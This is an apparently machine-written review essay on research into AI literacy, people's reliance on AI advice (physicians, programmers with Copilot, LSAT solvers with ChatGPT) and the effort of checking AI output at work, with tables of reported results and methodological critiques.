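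| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Discrimination (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician judged at least one passage supportive | 65% | 23% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| Physician judged no passage supportive | 8% | 66% | 0.99 | +0.91 |

Physicians who thought a passage backed the answer accepted far more of both the right and the wrong advice. They were much more willing to accept advice in general and, if anything, worse at telling right advice from wrong.

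The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the passages. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found some support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. The passages that misled physicians dealt with the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. Physicians who started out right and then saw apparent support for a wrong answer switched to it in 15 of 23 cases.

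Twenty-three cases is a small number, and the study doesn't prove that the passages caused the switching. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Every physician saw passages, so there was no comparison group without them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence independently.

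The experiment would be worth repeating with traffic lights, showing green for some wrong recommendations and red for some right ones. This would show whether trained doctors still examine the advice or have started to follow the colour instead.

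## People who know less about AI are keener to use it

The doctors in Pakistan did far better with GPT-4o than without it, so a course that put them off using it would have done harm. There is some reason to fear that lessons about AI could have this effect. Tully, Longoni and Appel tested about 4,700 people on their knowledge of AI and found that those who scored lower were usually keener to use it (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025).

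The three researchers measured people's knowledge without changing it, so their results can't show that a course would lower anyone's interest. They also studied how open people were to using AI, not how much they relied on it, so the results don't show who accepts wrong answers.

Most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues polled 432 people in four groups, and in each group between 64% and 74% said that people who know more about AI want to use it more. They also asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

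### The tests and the seven studies

Tully and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests of objective literacy. They wrote the first, with 25 questions, from teaching materials on AI and digital literacy. ChatGPT and Claude wrote the second, with one question for each of 17 skills that other researchers had listed as the core of AI literacy. These three questions are typical:

- Which of these does not run on AI: self-driving cars, Google's search algorithm, a basic calculator or chatbots? (The calculator.)
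- How do supervised machine-learning algorithms learn? (From labelled data.)
- Where does a "cloud" service store its data? (At a large server farm.)

The tests measure general technical knowledge, and partly general knowledge of any kind. In one study, people's AI scores correlated at .51 with their scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. Neither test covers whether chatbots invent facts or how to check an answer, the subjects of the lessons in Estonia and France.

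The correlations below are calculated from the published test statistics. A negative one means that people who knew less were keener.

| Who took part | Test | Measure of receptivity | Change in receptivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Index of AI expertise | Share of people agreeing with four statements about AI | 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of the index | −.60 |
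| 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 per right answer | −.23 |
| 401 online workers | 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | −.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | −.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreement with the same four statements (1 to 7) | −0.04 | −.07 |
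| 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | −.19 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human in ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.12 for "human" tasks, +0.08 for others | about −.24 and +.16 |

The country comparison has the largest correlation but is the weakest evidence. Its index of expertise counts things like AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it measures how many specialists a country has rather than what the opinion poll's respondents knew. One of the poll's four statements was that AI products will profoundly change daily life within five years, and someone who dreads AI could easily agree with that. Richer countries also have more AI specialists. When Tully and colleagues controlled for life expectancy, schooling and income, the correlation shrank by about 40%, though it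 remained significant.

The studies of individuals are more convincing, but the links in them are modest. Knowledge accounts for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in the US sample and about 0.5% in the study of 1,000 online participants. The link held for both technical questions and questions about limits and ethics. In the study of past use, it also held after the researchers controlled for gender, general knowledge, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology.

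### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues found no sign that people who know less favour AI because they overrate it. In the study of 1,000 people, lower scorers rated AI as less capable at tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane, and they were more afraid of its effect on humanity. In two smaller follow-up surveys about the 26 tasks, lower scorers rated AI's capability about the same as higher scorers did, but thought it less ethical to give AI these tasks (p = .031).

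Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because AI now does things that seem to require human qualities, such as humour or feeling. Someone who doesn't know how a computer could predict whether a joke is funny may see this as magic and feel awe, which makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in a large number of jokes is less impressed.

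To test this, the researchers asked the US sample how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People who scored lower on AI knowledge agreed more. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through a third factor, seeing AI as magical explained a small part of the link between knowledge and receptivity. Receptivity fell by 0.10 points for each right answer, and seeing AI as magical accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 points of that.

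The explanation had more support in the study of 1,000 people, where the researchers also measured awe. The link between knowing less about AI and being keener to use it was tiny in that study, and the path from low knowledge, through seeing AI as magical, to feeling awe was large enough to account for all of it.

Mediation analysis can't show whether awe or liking AI came first, because people answered all the questions in one sitting. People who already like AI may say it fills them with awe for that reason. One of the awe statements was "I feel that I am witness to something grand", which is close to saying that you favour AI.

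A better test is to make AI seem more magical and see whether people want to use it more. Tully and colleagues tried this in an extra study, reported in an appendix. They asked 1,032 US adults how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Half first read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI music, and the other half about its practicality and efficiency. The magical description made people no keener on average (a difference of 0.02 points out of 7, p = .846). The correlation between knowledge of AI and keenness to use it was somewhat stronger among those who read the magical description (−.12, compared with −.06), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .382). Both descriptions praised AI, so we can't tell from this study whether either made people keener than no description would have.

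### When people who know more are keener

If people who know less about AI like it more because it seems magical to them, the gap should be smaller for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Across the 26 tasks, the gap was smaller for objective tasks than for subjective ones.

In the last study, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to call for human qualities, while people who knew more were keener on it for more mechanical tasks. The study used ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same line of work. One group judged the human tasks, such as inventing a fusion dish that represents a cultural heritage, writing an opinion column or counselling the dying. The other group judged the mechanical ones, such as scaling up a recipe from six people to a hundred, checking a news outlet's sources or analysing medical test results.

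This could also be described as a difference in how much people's preference for AI depended on the task. In the published figures, people who scored one standard deviation below average favoured AI for the mechanical tasks by about 0.6 points more than for the human ones. For people one standard deviation above average, the gap was about 1.7 points, which suggests that the more knowledgeable people were selective about where they wanted AI rather than simply wary of it.

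Nobody checked how well AI did any of the tasks, so we can't tell whether this is good judgement. Checking a news outlet's sources counted as mechanical, but someone who knows that chatbots invent sources has good reason to want a human to do it. Preferring a human at a deathbed isn't a mistake either, however good the AI is.

### Doubts about the link

Of the seven studies, only the one on past use asked people about their own use of real products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed its data and confirmed the overall link. But the link came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. For each of these, between 65% and 78% of people reported no use in the past six months. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had 32% lower odds of having used such a tool.

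For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was much weaker. The predicted chance that a person had never used one was 27% at the lowest score and 35% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .387). The difference was significant when Inouzhe Valdes used the original paper's control variables (p = .010), so he doesn't claim there is no link. But lessons on AI's limits are mostly about chatbots, and the evidence from people's reported use of chatbots is weak.

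Careless answering might explain some of this. People who click at random do badly on a knowledge test, and their answers on a five-point scale average about 3. Because most people had never used an image generator or a meditation app, random answers about those tools would make someone look like an unusually keen user. Random answers would stand out much less on the question about writing assistants, where people's real answers covered the whole scale.

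Random clicking could partly explain the reversal in the last study. It pulls answers towards the middle of the scale whatever the task, so low scorers would seem keener on AI for tasks where most people want a human, and less keen for tasks where most people want AI.

In most of their studies, Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed a simple attention check, and the link among undergraduates remained when they dropped the 42% who had failed one. But a check such as "What is 12 − 4?" at the start of a survey doesn't catch someone who stops reading five minutes later. Carelessness could therefore have inflated some of the correlations, though it probably doesn't fully explain them, and it doesn't explain the country comparison.

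### Why self-rated literacy can give the opposite result

Surveys that ask people to rate their own AI literacy can easily find that those who rate themselves higher use AI more. *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) reports both this pattern and the reverse among the same 212 first-year students at the University of Louisville.

| | Less experience with AI (111 students) | More experience with AI (101 students) | p-value |
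|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test questions answered correctly | 60% | 55% | .035 |
| Self-rated literacy overall, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | below .001 |
| Self-rated skill in using AI | 0.53 | 0.70 | below .001 |
| Self-rated skill in evaluating AI | 0.54 | 0.67 | below .001 |
| Self-rated awareness of AI | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| Self-rated ethical use of AI | 0.72 | 0.64 | .464 |

The more experienced students rated their AI literacy higher but scored slightly worse on the test. Self-ratings and test scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of .07). Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may increase confidence without improving understanding.

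The difference in test scores is only about half a question out of 11, and the test was not very reliable, even after the researchers discarded nine other questions because the answers were so inconsistent. The difference in self-ratings is larger, and it comes from the questions about using and evaluating AI, which a regular user would naturally answer with confidence.

Some questionnaires count use itself as literacy. The eight-item literacy scale in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, includes how often people use products such as ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT every day therefore raises a person's score, whatever she understands about it. A study that compared these scores with use would find a positive relationship partly because the scores already include use.

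Self-ratings and tests seem to identify different people as AI-literate. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that used both and found an average correlation of .055 between the two (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156). All three studies came from one research programme and used related self-rating scales, so this is not a firm estimate for people in general. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found weak correlations, from .07 to .24, between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test among 288 teachers in Taiwan.

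Because the two measures are so weakly correlated, AI use can rise with one and fall with the other. Conflicting headlines about whether AI-literate people use AI more or less may therefore both be accurate about what researchers measured.

People who know more about AI may also trust it less, depending on the kind of knowledge tested. Verí describes a 2026 study in which Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested 800 adults in Israel. People trusted generative AI less if they scored higher on questions about its social side or about what counts as reliable knowledge.

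The choice of measure also matters for judging courses. Among the 186 Taiwanese teachers who had already had some AI literacy education, Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 75 who rated themselves slightly above average but scored about average or below. They found no such group among the 102 teachers without that education. The teachers were not randomly assigned, so the education may not have caused the overconfidence, but a school that relied on self-ratings would count these 75 as successes.

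### Whether a course would make people less keen

Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. They base this prediction on comparisons between people who differed in many ways besides their knowledge of AI. They say they measured literacy because it is hard to change quickly, and they call for studies of how AI education affects receptivity to AI.

Even if the whole link were causal, a course would probably have a modest effect. If it raised people's scores by one standard deviation, which would be difficult, receptivity would fall by about 0.1 points out of 7 based on the published slope from the study of 1,000 people, or by about 0.5 points based on the slope from the US sample.

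A course could also make people keener to use AI. In the study of 1,000 people, those who knew more felt less awe, but they also thought AI more capable and feared it less. If teaching has all three effects, the loss of awe would make people less keen, while the other two would make them keener. People who learn to use a chatbot well may also find more uses for it. Pupils' attitude to AI barely changed after the French workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, but a questionnaire can't show whether they went on to use it more or less. To find out whether a course changes use, researchers would have to assign people to it at random and track their AI use over the next few months, preferably from usage records.

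### Selling AI as magic

In their article, Tully and colleagues advise companies to consider aiming AI products at people who know less about AI, and to promote "an aura of magic" when they do. For customers who know more, they suggest advertising AI's skill at more mechanical tasks. An earlier abstract, available in Bocconi University's repository, included the suggestion that keeping this aura of magic could help adoption, but the published abstract omits it.

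In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, Tully, Longoni and Appel say they aren't calling on companies to exploit people who know less. They warn that these customers may overestimate what AI can do, and ask companies to be clear about its limits. They also say that people who know more are slower to adopt AI because they focus on its technical limits and ethical problems. This is hard to reconcile with the original studies, in which people who knew more thought AI was more ethical, and at least as capable, than people who knew less did.

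The advice may not work. In the one experiment that tried it, describing AI as magical did not make people any keener to use it. A more basic objection is that a company profits from a sale whatever the buyer believes, but the buyer benefits only if the product does the job. Someone who buys a chatbot because it seems magical may still get good use out of it, but she won't know which jobs to give it, and the first bad mistake may put her off altogether.

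For the same reason, a fall in receptivity isn't necessarily bad. It would be a loss if a doctor stopped consulting a model that improves her diagnoses. But little seems to be gained or lost if a person who used to be indifferent now slightly prefers a human to think up a funny story. In the study of undergraduates, the top of the receptivity scale meant having the chatbot write the assignment and handing it in unchanged, so teachers would have welcomed a lesson that made AI less appealing and moved students down that scale.

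## What AI-literate people do with bad advice and how they judge their own work

People who report less enthusiasm for AI in a survey may still accept its mistakes when they use it. Two studies of people working with an AI address this problem more directly, but they seem to disagree about whether AI literacy helps. In a programming experiment, people with higher AI literacy took less of the AI's advice, especially when it was bad. When people solved logic problems with ChatGPT, those with higher AI literacy judged their own scores less accurately.

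Both can be true, since someone may doubt an AI's answer and still overrate her own work. The programming result is also less favorable to AI literacy than it first looks, because the more AI-literate programmers followed less of the good advice as well as less of the bad.

### Programmers and made-up column names

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) studied what programmers do when an AI coding assistant makes something up. The researchers submitted their plan to the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* (BISE) before collecting any data, and the journal accepted it in January 2025, according to BISE's *Registered Reports*. Under this arrangement, a journal provisionally agrees to publish a study if the researchers follow their plan, so they have less reason to search the data for a striking result. The article appeared in 2026.

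The plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, called for at least 550 people in the United States who said they could program, and the experiment had 542. Participants first filled in an AI literacy scale, then did three short Python programming tasks. On each task, they wrote their own code, saw code from the assistant GitHub Copilot, and could revise their own. Afterwards they learned what share of the hidden tests their code and Copilot's had passed. Each participant earned £1 for taking part and about 10 pence more for each version of their code that passed every test.

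| | Warm-up task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-advice group | good advice | bad advice | good advice |
| Good-advice group | good advice | good advice | good advice |

In the plan's example, the task is to remove rows with missing values from a table of job adverts. Copilot had no access to the table, so its code used likely column names instead of the real ones. The bad version includes Location, Industry and Sector, which the good version leaves out. Code that refers to a nonexistent column will fail. Participants had an image of the data, so they could probably find the error in seconds by comparing the names. Checking therefore takes much less effort here than in the Estonian maths puzzles or the Pakistani medical cases.

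The researchers chose a 2023 scale by Weber and colleagues to measure AI literacy. It appears to be the test with right answers that Weber, Pinski and Baum presented as a step towards measuring AI literacy objectively, but the plan also describes participants as "reporting" their literacy. If the scale is that test, the experiment measures literacy objectively.

### How far the programmers followed Copilot

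Leffrang and colleagues measured how far each participant changed her code in Copilot's direction:

weight of advice = (distance from her first version to her final version) / (distance from her first version to Copilot's version)

A value of 0 means she changed nothing, and a value of 1 means she adopted Copilot's code in full. The researchers planned to calculate this value by comparing the characters, words and meaning of the code, then averaging the three results.

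Leffrang and colleagues report in their abstract that the more AI-literate participants took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". In his doctoral thesis, *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, Leffrang (2025) calls this mistrust beneficial when the advice is bad and potentially harmful when it is good. Neither summary gives a figure for how much less advice they took.

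The programmers with higher literacy therefore seem to have been both more cautious in general and better at telling good advice from bad, although the weight of advice is only a rough measure of either.

A participant who starts with an empty page, copies Copilot's code, and deletes the three made-up column names has used the advice about as well as anyone could. But those names make up only about a fifth of the characters in the code, so her weight of advice, counted by characters, is still about 0.8. Someone who copies the code with the error in it gets a 1. The measure therefore gives similar scores to a participant who corrected the AI and one who accepted its mistake.

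A low weight of advice also doesn't always mean underreliance. The researchers planned to use tasks on which people averaged less than 70%, but many participants may still have had working code before they saw Copilot's. They could keep their own code without doing worse, even when Copilot's also worked. To find out whether the more literate participants did worse by ignoring good advice, the researchers would have to test whether their final code worked, which the plan includes as an extra check.

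Each participant also saw at most one piece of bad advice, so the experiment can compare groups but can't show how well any one person tells good code from bad.

The study plan excluded anyone who couldn't say afterwards which task Copilot had done worst on, and this could affect the main result. Participants had already seen the test results, so those who failed this question had probably paid little attention, and some may have copied the bad code without reading it. Leaving them out makes the findings a better guide to attentive programmers than to careless ones.

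The researchers also planned to adjust for how much participants trusted and distrusted AI, which they asked about after the tasks. If knowing more about AI makes people distrust it, and that distrust makes them take less advice, adjusting for distrust would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. They planned to report whether the results changed without the adjustments, which should reveal any such problem.

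Wariness also may not rise steadily with knowledge. In another experiment in Leffrang's thesis, 115 people estimated the market values of football players with an algorithm's help. People with low or high statistical literacy took more of its advice than those in between. Statistical literacy isn't the same as AI literacy, and the sample was small. But if AI literacy works similarly, a lesson could make a beginner warier and an intermediate student more trusting.

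### Putting an error down to the AI or to the situation

Leffrang and colleagues explain their result by *correspondence bias*, people's tendency to attribute someone's behaviour to their character and overlook the situation. Their plan describes a 1977 experiment in which Ross and colleagues asked people whether they would wear a signboard with a message on it. Those who were willing expected others to be willing too, and they attributed a refusal to something about the person who refused, such as political views.

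In the Copilot experiment, a participant shows the bias if she concludes that Copilot is bad at programming, when it produced the wrong names because nobody had given it the file. The researchers draw on work by Gilbert and Malone for three reasons why she might do so:

- She doesn't know that Copilot lacked the file.
- She expected its code to be perfect, so a mistake looks like proof that it is no good.
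- She forms a bad impression at once and lacks the motivation or ability to revise it.

They expected AI-literate people to be less prone to all of these, so they predicted that the more literate would take less of Copilot's advice while it was bad, because they knew that such errors happen. They also predicted that the more literate would recover faster on the next task, taking more good advice than less literate people who had seen the same error.

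The plan's abstract predicts both caution and faster recovery, but in the finished paper's abstract, Leffrang and colleagues report the caution and not the faster recovery. They also write of "beneficial and detrimental mistrust", where the plan mentioned only the beneficial kind, and they added a question mark to the title. The faster recovery probably didn't appear, or didn't appear clearly.

The prediction was doubtful anyway. Blaming an error on the situation is a reason to trust the AI again only if the situation has changed, and as far as participants knew, Copilot still had no access to the data on the third task. Someone who understood why it had produced false column names should have expected more false names, so the sensible response was to check the names and use the rest of the code.

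Blaming Copilot may not be a bias, either. Leffrang and colleagues argue that the missing information fully explains the error, because the model correctly produced the most likely suggestion from what it had. But a human colleague who hadn't seen the file would probably ask what the columns were called. A program that invents the names without any warning has a real defect, even if better instructions would have avoided the problem. It is more useful for a programmer to know that Copilot makes up names when it lacks information than to decide whether the missing information or the program was to blame.

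The researchers asked participants why they thought Copilot had performed as it did on the second task, what they had expected of it, and how its performance had influenced them on the last task. The answers can show whether more literate people mention missing information more often when explaining the error, but they can't show that this belief changed how much advice people took, because participants gave their explanations only after finishing the tasks and seeing the test results. Someone who had rejected the third suggestion for no clear reason could easily have come up with a reason when asked.

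A single task after an error is also weak evidence of what people do in the longer run. Elsewhere in his thesis, Leffrang reports on 87 people who repeatedly forecast quantities such as river levels with advice from an algorithm. They showed no sign of algorithm aversion right after bad advice, and they relied on the algorithm more over time.

### Overestimating one's score with ChatGPT

The programmers learned after every task whether their code worked. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked how well people who have used an AI can judge their results for themselves. They released *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* in 2024 and later published it in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

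In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the law school admission test that Bo and colleagues also used. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

Someone who matched those averages would solve 9 problems alone and 12 with ChatGPT, but would believe she had solved 16 with its help. Eight of her answers would be wrong and she would think only four were, so she would accept at least four wrong answers as correct and have little reason to check them. This doesn't quite measure overreliance, because some of the wrong answers may be her own rather than ChatGPT's.

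Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire on which people rate their own technical understanding of AI and their ability to appraise it critically and use it. People with higher literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Those who claimed more technical knowledge were more confident but less precise. The abstract gives the direction of this link but not its strength, so it doesn't follow that most people who rate themselves highly are badly overconfident.

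On these problems, the people who score lowest usually overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. The effect disappeared among people using ChatGPT, though they still overestimated their scores on average. It may have disappeared because everyone had much the same help, so scores depended less on a person's own skill, and skilled people lost some of their advantage in judging how well they had done.

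ChatGPT may not have caused the 4-point overestimate, since people often overrate themselves on such tests without any AI. The first study also compared its participants with a separate population, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to work with or without ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave's first experiment did include a group without a chatbot. People with the chatbot were 12 percentage points more confident than that group but only about 5 points more accurate, averaged over right and wrong advice.

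Working with AI doesn't always lead people to overestimate themselves, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and on average they did better than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions, and the group with an AI assistant and no further support by 0.53. The five groups did not differ significantly (p = .219). Predicting a test score is a different task from judging finished answers that an AI helped to produce. A fluent explanation may well make a finished answer look better than it is, but it gives less reason for confidence about questions still to come.

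### Why the two findings need not conflict

An invented example shows how the same person could look good in one study and bad in the other. ChatGPT answers 20 problems, 14 of them correctly. Anna accepts all its answers. Beth knows more about AI and rejects five of them, two wrong and three right. She replaces them with her own answers, two of which are right.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
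| Right answers rejected | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Actual score | 14 | 13 |
| Score she expects | 15 | 18 |

Beth overrelies less than Anna, but she overestimates her score by 5 points, compared with Anna's 1, because she believes she has caught and corrected five mistakes. Leffrang and colleagues would find that Beth took less advice, especially bad advice, while Fernandes and colleagues would find that she was a poor judge of her own work.

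Knowing about AI's faults could cause both results. Someone who has learned that chatbots invent facts may look harder for invented ones, and then assume that the rest must be right. This is only a guess, but Leffrang and colleagues may have the data to test it. They planned to ask participants to rate their certainty on a four-point scale after each task, and they know which code passed the tests, so they could check whether the more literate programmers were also more certain about code that failed.

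The two teams may also have picked out different people as AI-literate. Fernandes and colleagues used self-ratings, while Leffrang and colleagues appear to have used a test, and self-ratings and test scores hardly agree. Self-ratings are a particular problem in a study of overconfidence, because a person who thinks well of herself in general will probably say both that she understands AI and that she got most of the problems right. The link between literacy and overestimation might then come from her general self-confidence and have little to do with AI. Repeating Fernandes and colleagues' study with a knowledge test would help to settle this. If the link disappeared, knowledge of AI would probably not be what makes people overconfident.

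The choice of scale can't be the whole explanation, because people who rate themselves as familiar with AI can also be less likely to follow its advice. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who called themselves unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to align their treatment decisions with its recommendations. That result resembles the one for the programmers, even though the clinicians described their own familiarity.

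Whether extra confidence makes people judge themselves less accurately also depends on whether they start out overestimating or underestimating their performance. Fernandes and colleagues' participants already overestimated theirs by about 4 points on average, so anything that raised a typical person's estimate made it worse. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated theirs by about half a question to one question, so a little more confidence would have improved their estimates. AI-literate people may therefore judge themselves less accurately on some tasks rather than in general.

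An overall estimate also doesn't show whether a person knows *which* of her answers are doubtful, which matters more for catching errors. Researchers can measure this by the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that her confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the average was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the AI assistant alone, and the groups did not differ reliably. Nearly half the participants in those two groups had no value because their answers were all right or all wrong.

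How much people overestimate their scores doesn't show whether they can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and they need that ability to catch an AI's errors. Someone who expects 16 points and gets 12 may still know which answers to check first, while someone who predicts her total correctly may have no idea where her mistakes are.

### What a lesson might do to caution and confidence

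Both teams compared people who already differed in AI literacy, rather than teaching anyone about AI, and those people surely differed in other ways. A programmer may know a lot about AI because her job depends on using it carefully, and the job could explain her caution. Good results from chatbots may lead someone both to rate herself as AI-literate and to expect to do well on the next task. In either case, a lesson wouldn't necessarily make an untrained person behave the same way.

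A 2023 teaching experiment by Pinski, Adam and Benlian, described in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, had a result that is unexpected given the comparison of programmers. People who read about AI handed over tasks to it 14.1 percentage points more often. This could be sensible, because the AI improved their performance on average. Yet the same people said they were less likely to use AI in future.

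Leffrang and colleagues suggest that findings on AI literacy are mixed partly because the quality of the advice differs between experiments. When most of the advice is good, people who follow a lot of it appear to have good judgment. Their own experiment includes both good and bad advice, but it doesn't teach participants about AI, so it can't show whether Pinski and colleagues' readers would also have followed more bad advice.

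There is even less evidence on confidence. The Estonian text did not make students more confident in their answers, but the sample was very small. Xiao, Hou and colleagues' pupils became more confident about using AI to learn as they practised writing prompts, but this did not measure their confidence that an answer was right. A lesson in using AI might raise confidence more than a lesson about its mistakes. A trial could easily test this by asking trained and untrained people to guess their scores and mark the answers they would check first, before telling them how they did.

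## Critical thinking and the effort of checking AI at work

Knowing which AI answers to doubt helps only if people take the time to check them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI in their jobs. People reported thinking critically about a task less often when they were more confident that the AI could do it, and more often when they were more confident in their own ability.

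Confidence is different from AI literacy, though, so the survey doesn't show that people who know more about AI find it more work to supervise. No study seems to show this. But we can estimate when extra checking is worthwhile by comparing the time a check takes with the time it is likely to save. A lesson that makes people more suspicious of AI saves them time if they had underestimated how often it is wrong, but can easily waste their time if they hadn't.

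### What the survey asked

Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. Each person described three real tasks, which gave the researchers 936 usable examples.

For each example, people said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

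Lee and colleagues defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six mental activities long used in education: recalling facts, understanding them, applying them to a problem, analysing, synthesising and evaluating. People rated how the AI had changed the effort each activity took, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

The answers to the yes-or-no question depended more on people's own idea of critical thinking, although the researchers first showed them examples, such as checking the tone of an e-mail or verifying a piece of code. Some people counted writing a better prompt or making a text sound less like AI, so a "yes" doesn't always mean that someone looked for mistakes.

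The survey measured people's confidence, their trust and how much effort they felt. It didn't measure AI literacy or time spent, and it can't measure overreliance because nobody checked whether the AI's output was right.

### Confidence and critical thinking

People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting it (p < .001). If a person had a 50% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would correspond to a chance of about 33%.

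The links with self-confidence are weaker. Each point of confidence in doing the task alone went with 30% higher odds (p = .026), and each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output with 36% higher odds (p = .046). General trust in AI made no difference once the analysis controlled for confidence in the particular task.

Less critical thinking isn't always a mistake. People may be confident in the AI because it is good at the task, and 55 participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Without knowing how often the AI was wrong, we can't tell whether their confidence was justified.

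The ratings of effort show where people felt the AI helped least. The third column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI | Change in effort for each extra point of confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% | −0.11 |
| Understanding | 79% | 5% | −0.13 |
| Applying | 69% | 5% | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Analysing | 72% | 4% | −0.15 |
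| Synthesising | 76% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Evaluating | 55% | 16% | −0.23 |

Evaluating was the activity that most often became harder, and how much effort it seemed to take depended more on confidence in the AI than it did for any other activity. People who were more confident in their own ability reported slightly more effort in evaluating (+0.10 per point) and applying (+0.08), on a scale from −2 to +2.

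"Less effort" could mean that a person thought just as hard with the AI's support, handed the thinking over to it, or simply thought less. Lee and colleagues noticed that people sometimes confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, particularly when they were happy with the result. The survey did not measure how well anyone thought, though it is often taken as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking.

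### From producing to checking

People's written answers help explain the ratings. For recalling and understanding, effort moved from finding information to verifying it. For applying knowledge, it moved from solving the problem to fitting the AI's answer into the rest of the work. For the other three activities, it moved from doing the task to what Lee and colleagues call "stewardship", which means steering the AI, judging its output and taking responsibility for the result.

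A lawyer who used ChatGPT to search for relevant laws found that it made things up to support whatever he was arguing, and that checking its answers by hand took valuable time. For another person, fitting AI-generated code into his existing program took more effort than writing the code himself would have. A nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics and compared it with her hospital's guidelines.

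Lee and colleagues recommend training in verification, integration and stewardship, along with practice in the older skills of finding information and solving problems. The reasons people gave for not thinking critically suggest that lessons about AI would solve only part of the problem. Eighty-three people cited trust in the AI or reliance on it, which a lesson might well change. But 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 lacked time. One of those short of time, a sales representative, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job.

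### Does AI literacy make supervising AI harder work?

The survey's closest measure of AI literacy is people's confidence in evaluating the AI's output, which is a self-rating of one part of literacy. This confidence had no reliable link with felt effort in any of the six activities, though the link for analysing was close to significant (+0.10, p = .06). People who were more confident in doing the task without AI did report more effort, but a good accountant can have that confidence without knowing anything about language models. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI-literate people find supervision more tiring.

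As of October 2026, no published study seems to have compared AI literacy with the effort people feel in supervising AI, though one may exist. Interviews and surveys of programmers show that supervising AI can feel like hard work. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner said he had to work harder with AI because he was accountable for the result and had to read it line by line. Developers in *What Needs Attention?* (2025) described the effort of writing prompts and of checking and modifying AI output. The practitioners blamed their accountability for the extra work, and the interviewers did not measure how much they knew about AI.

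How much effort a task seems to take can also differ a lot from how long it takes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and the tools have since changed. METR's 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. Still, people who believe they were faster when they were slower are unlikely to be good judges of how long they spend checking.

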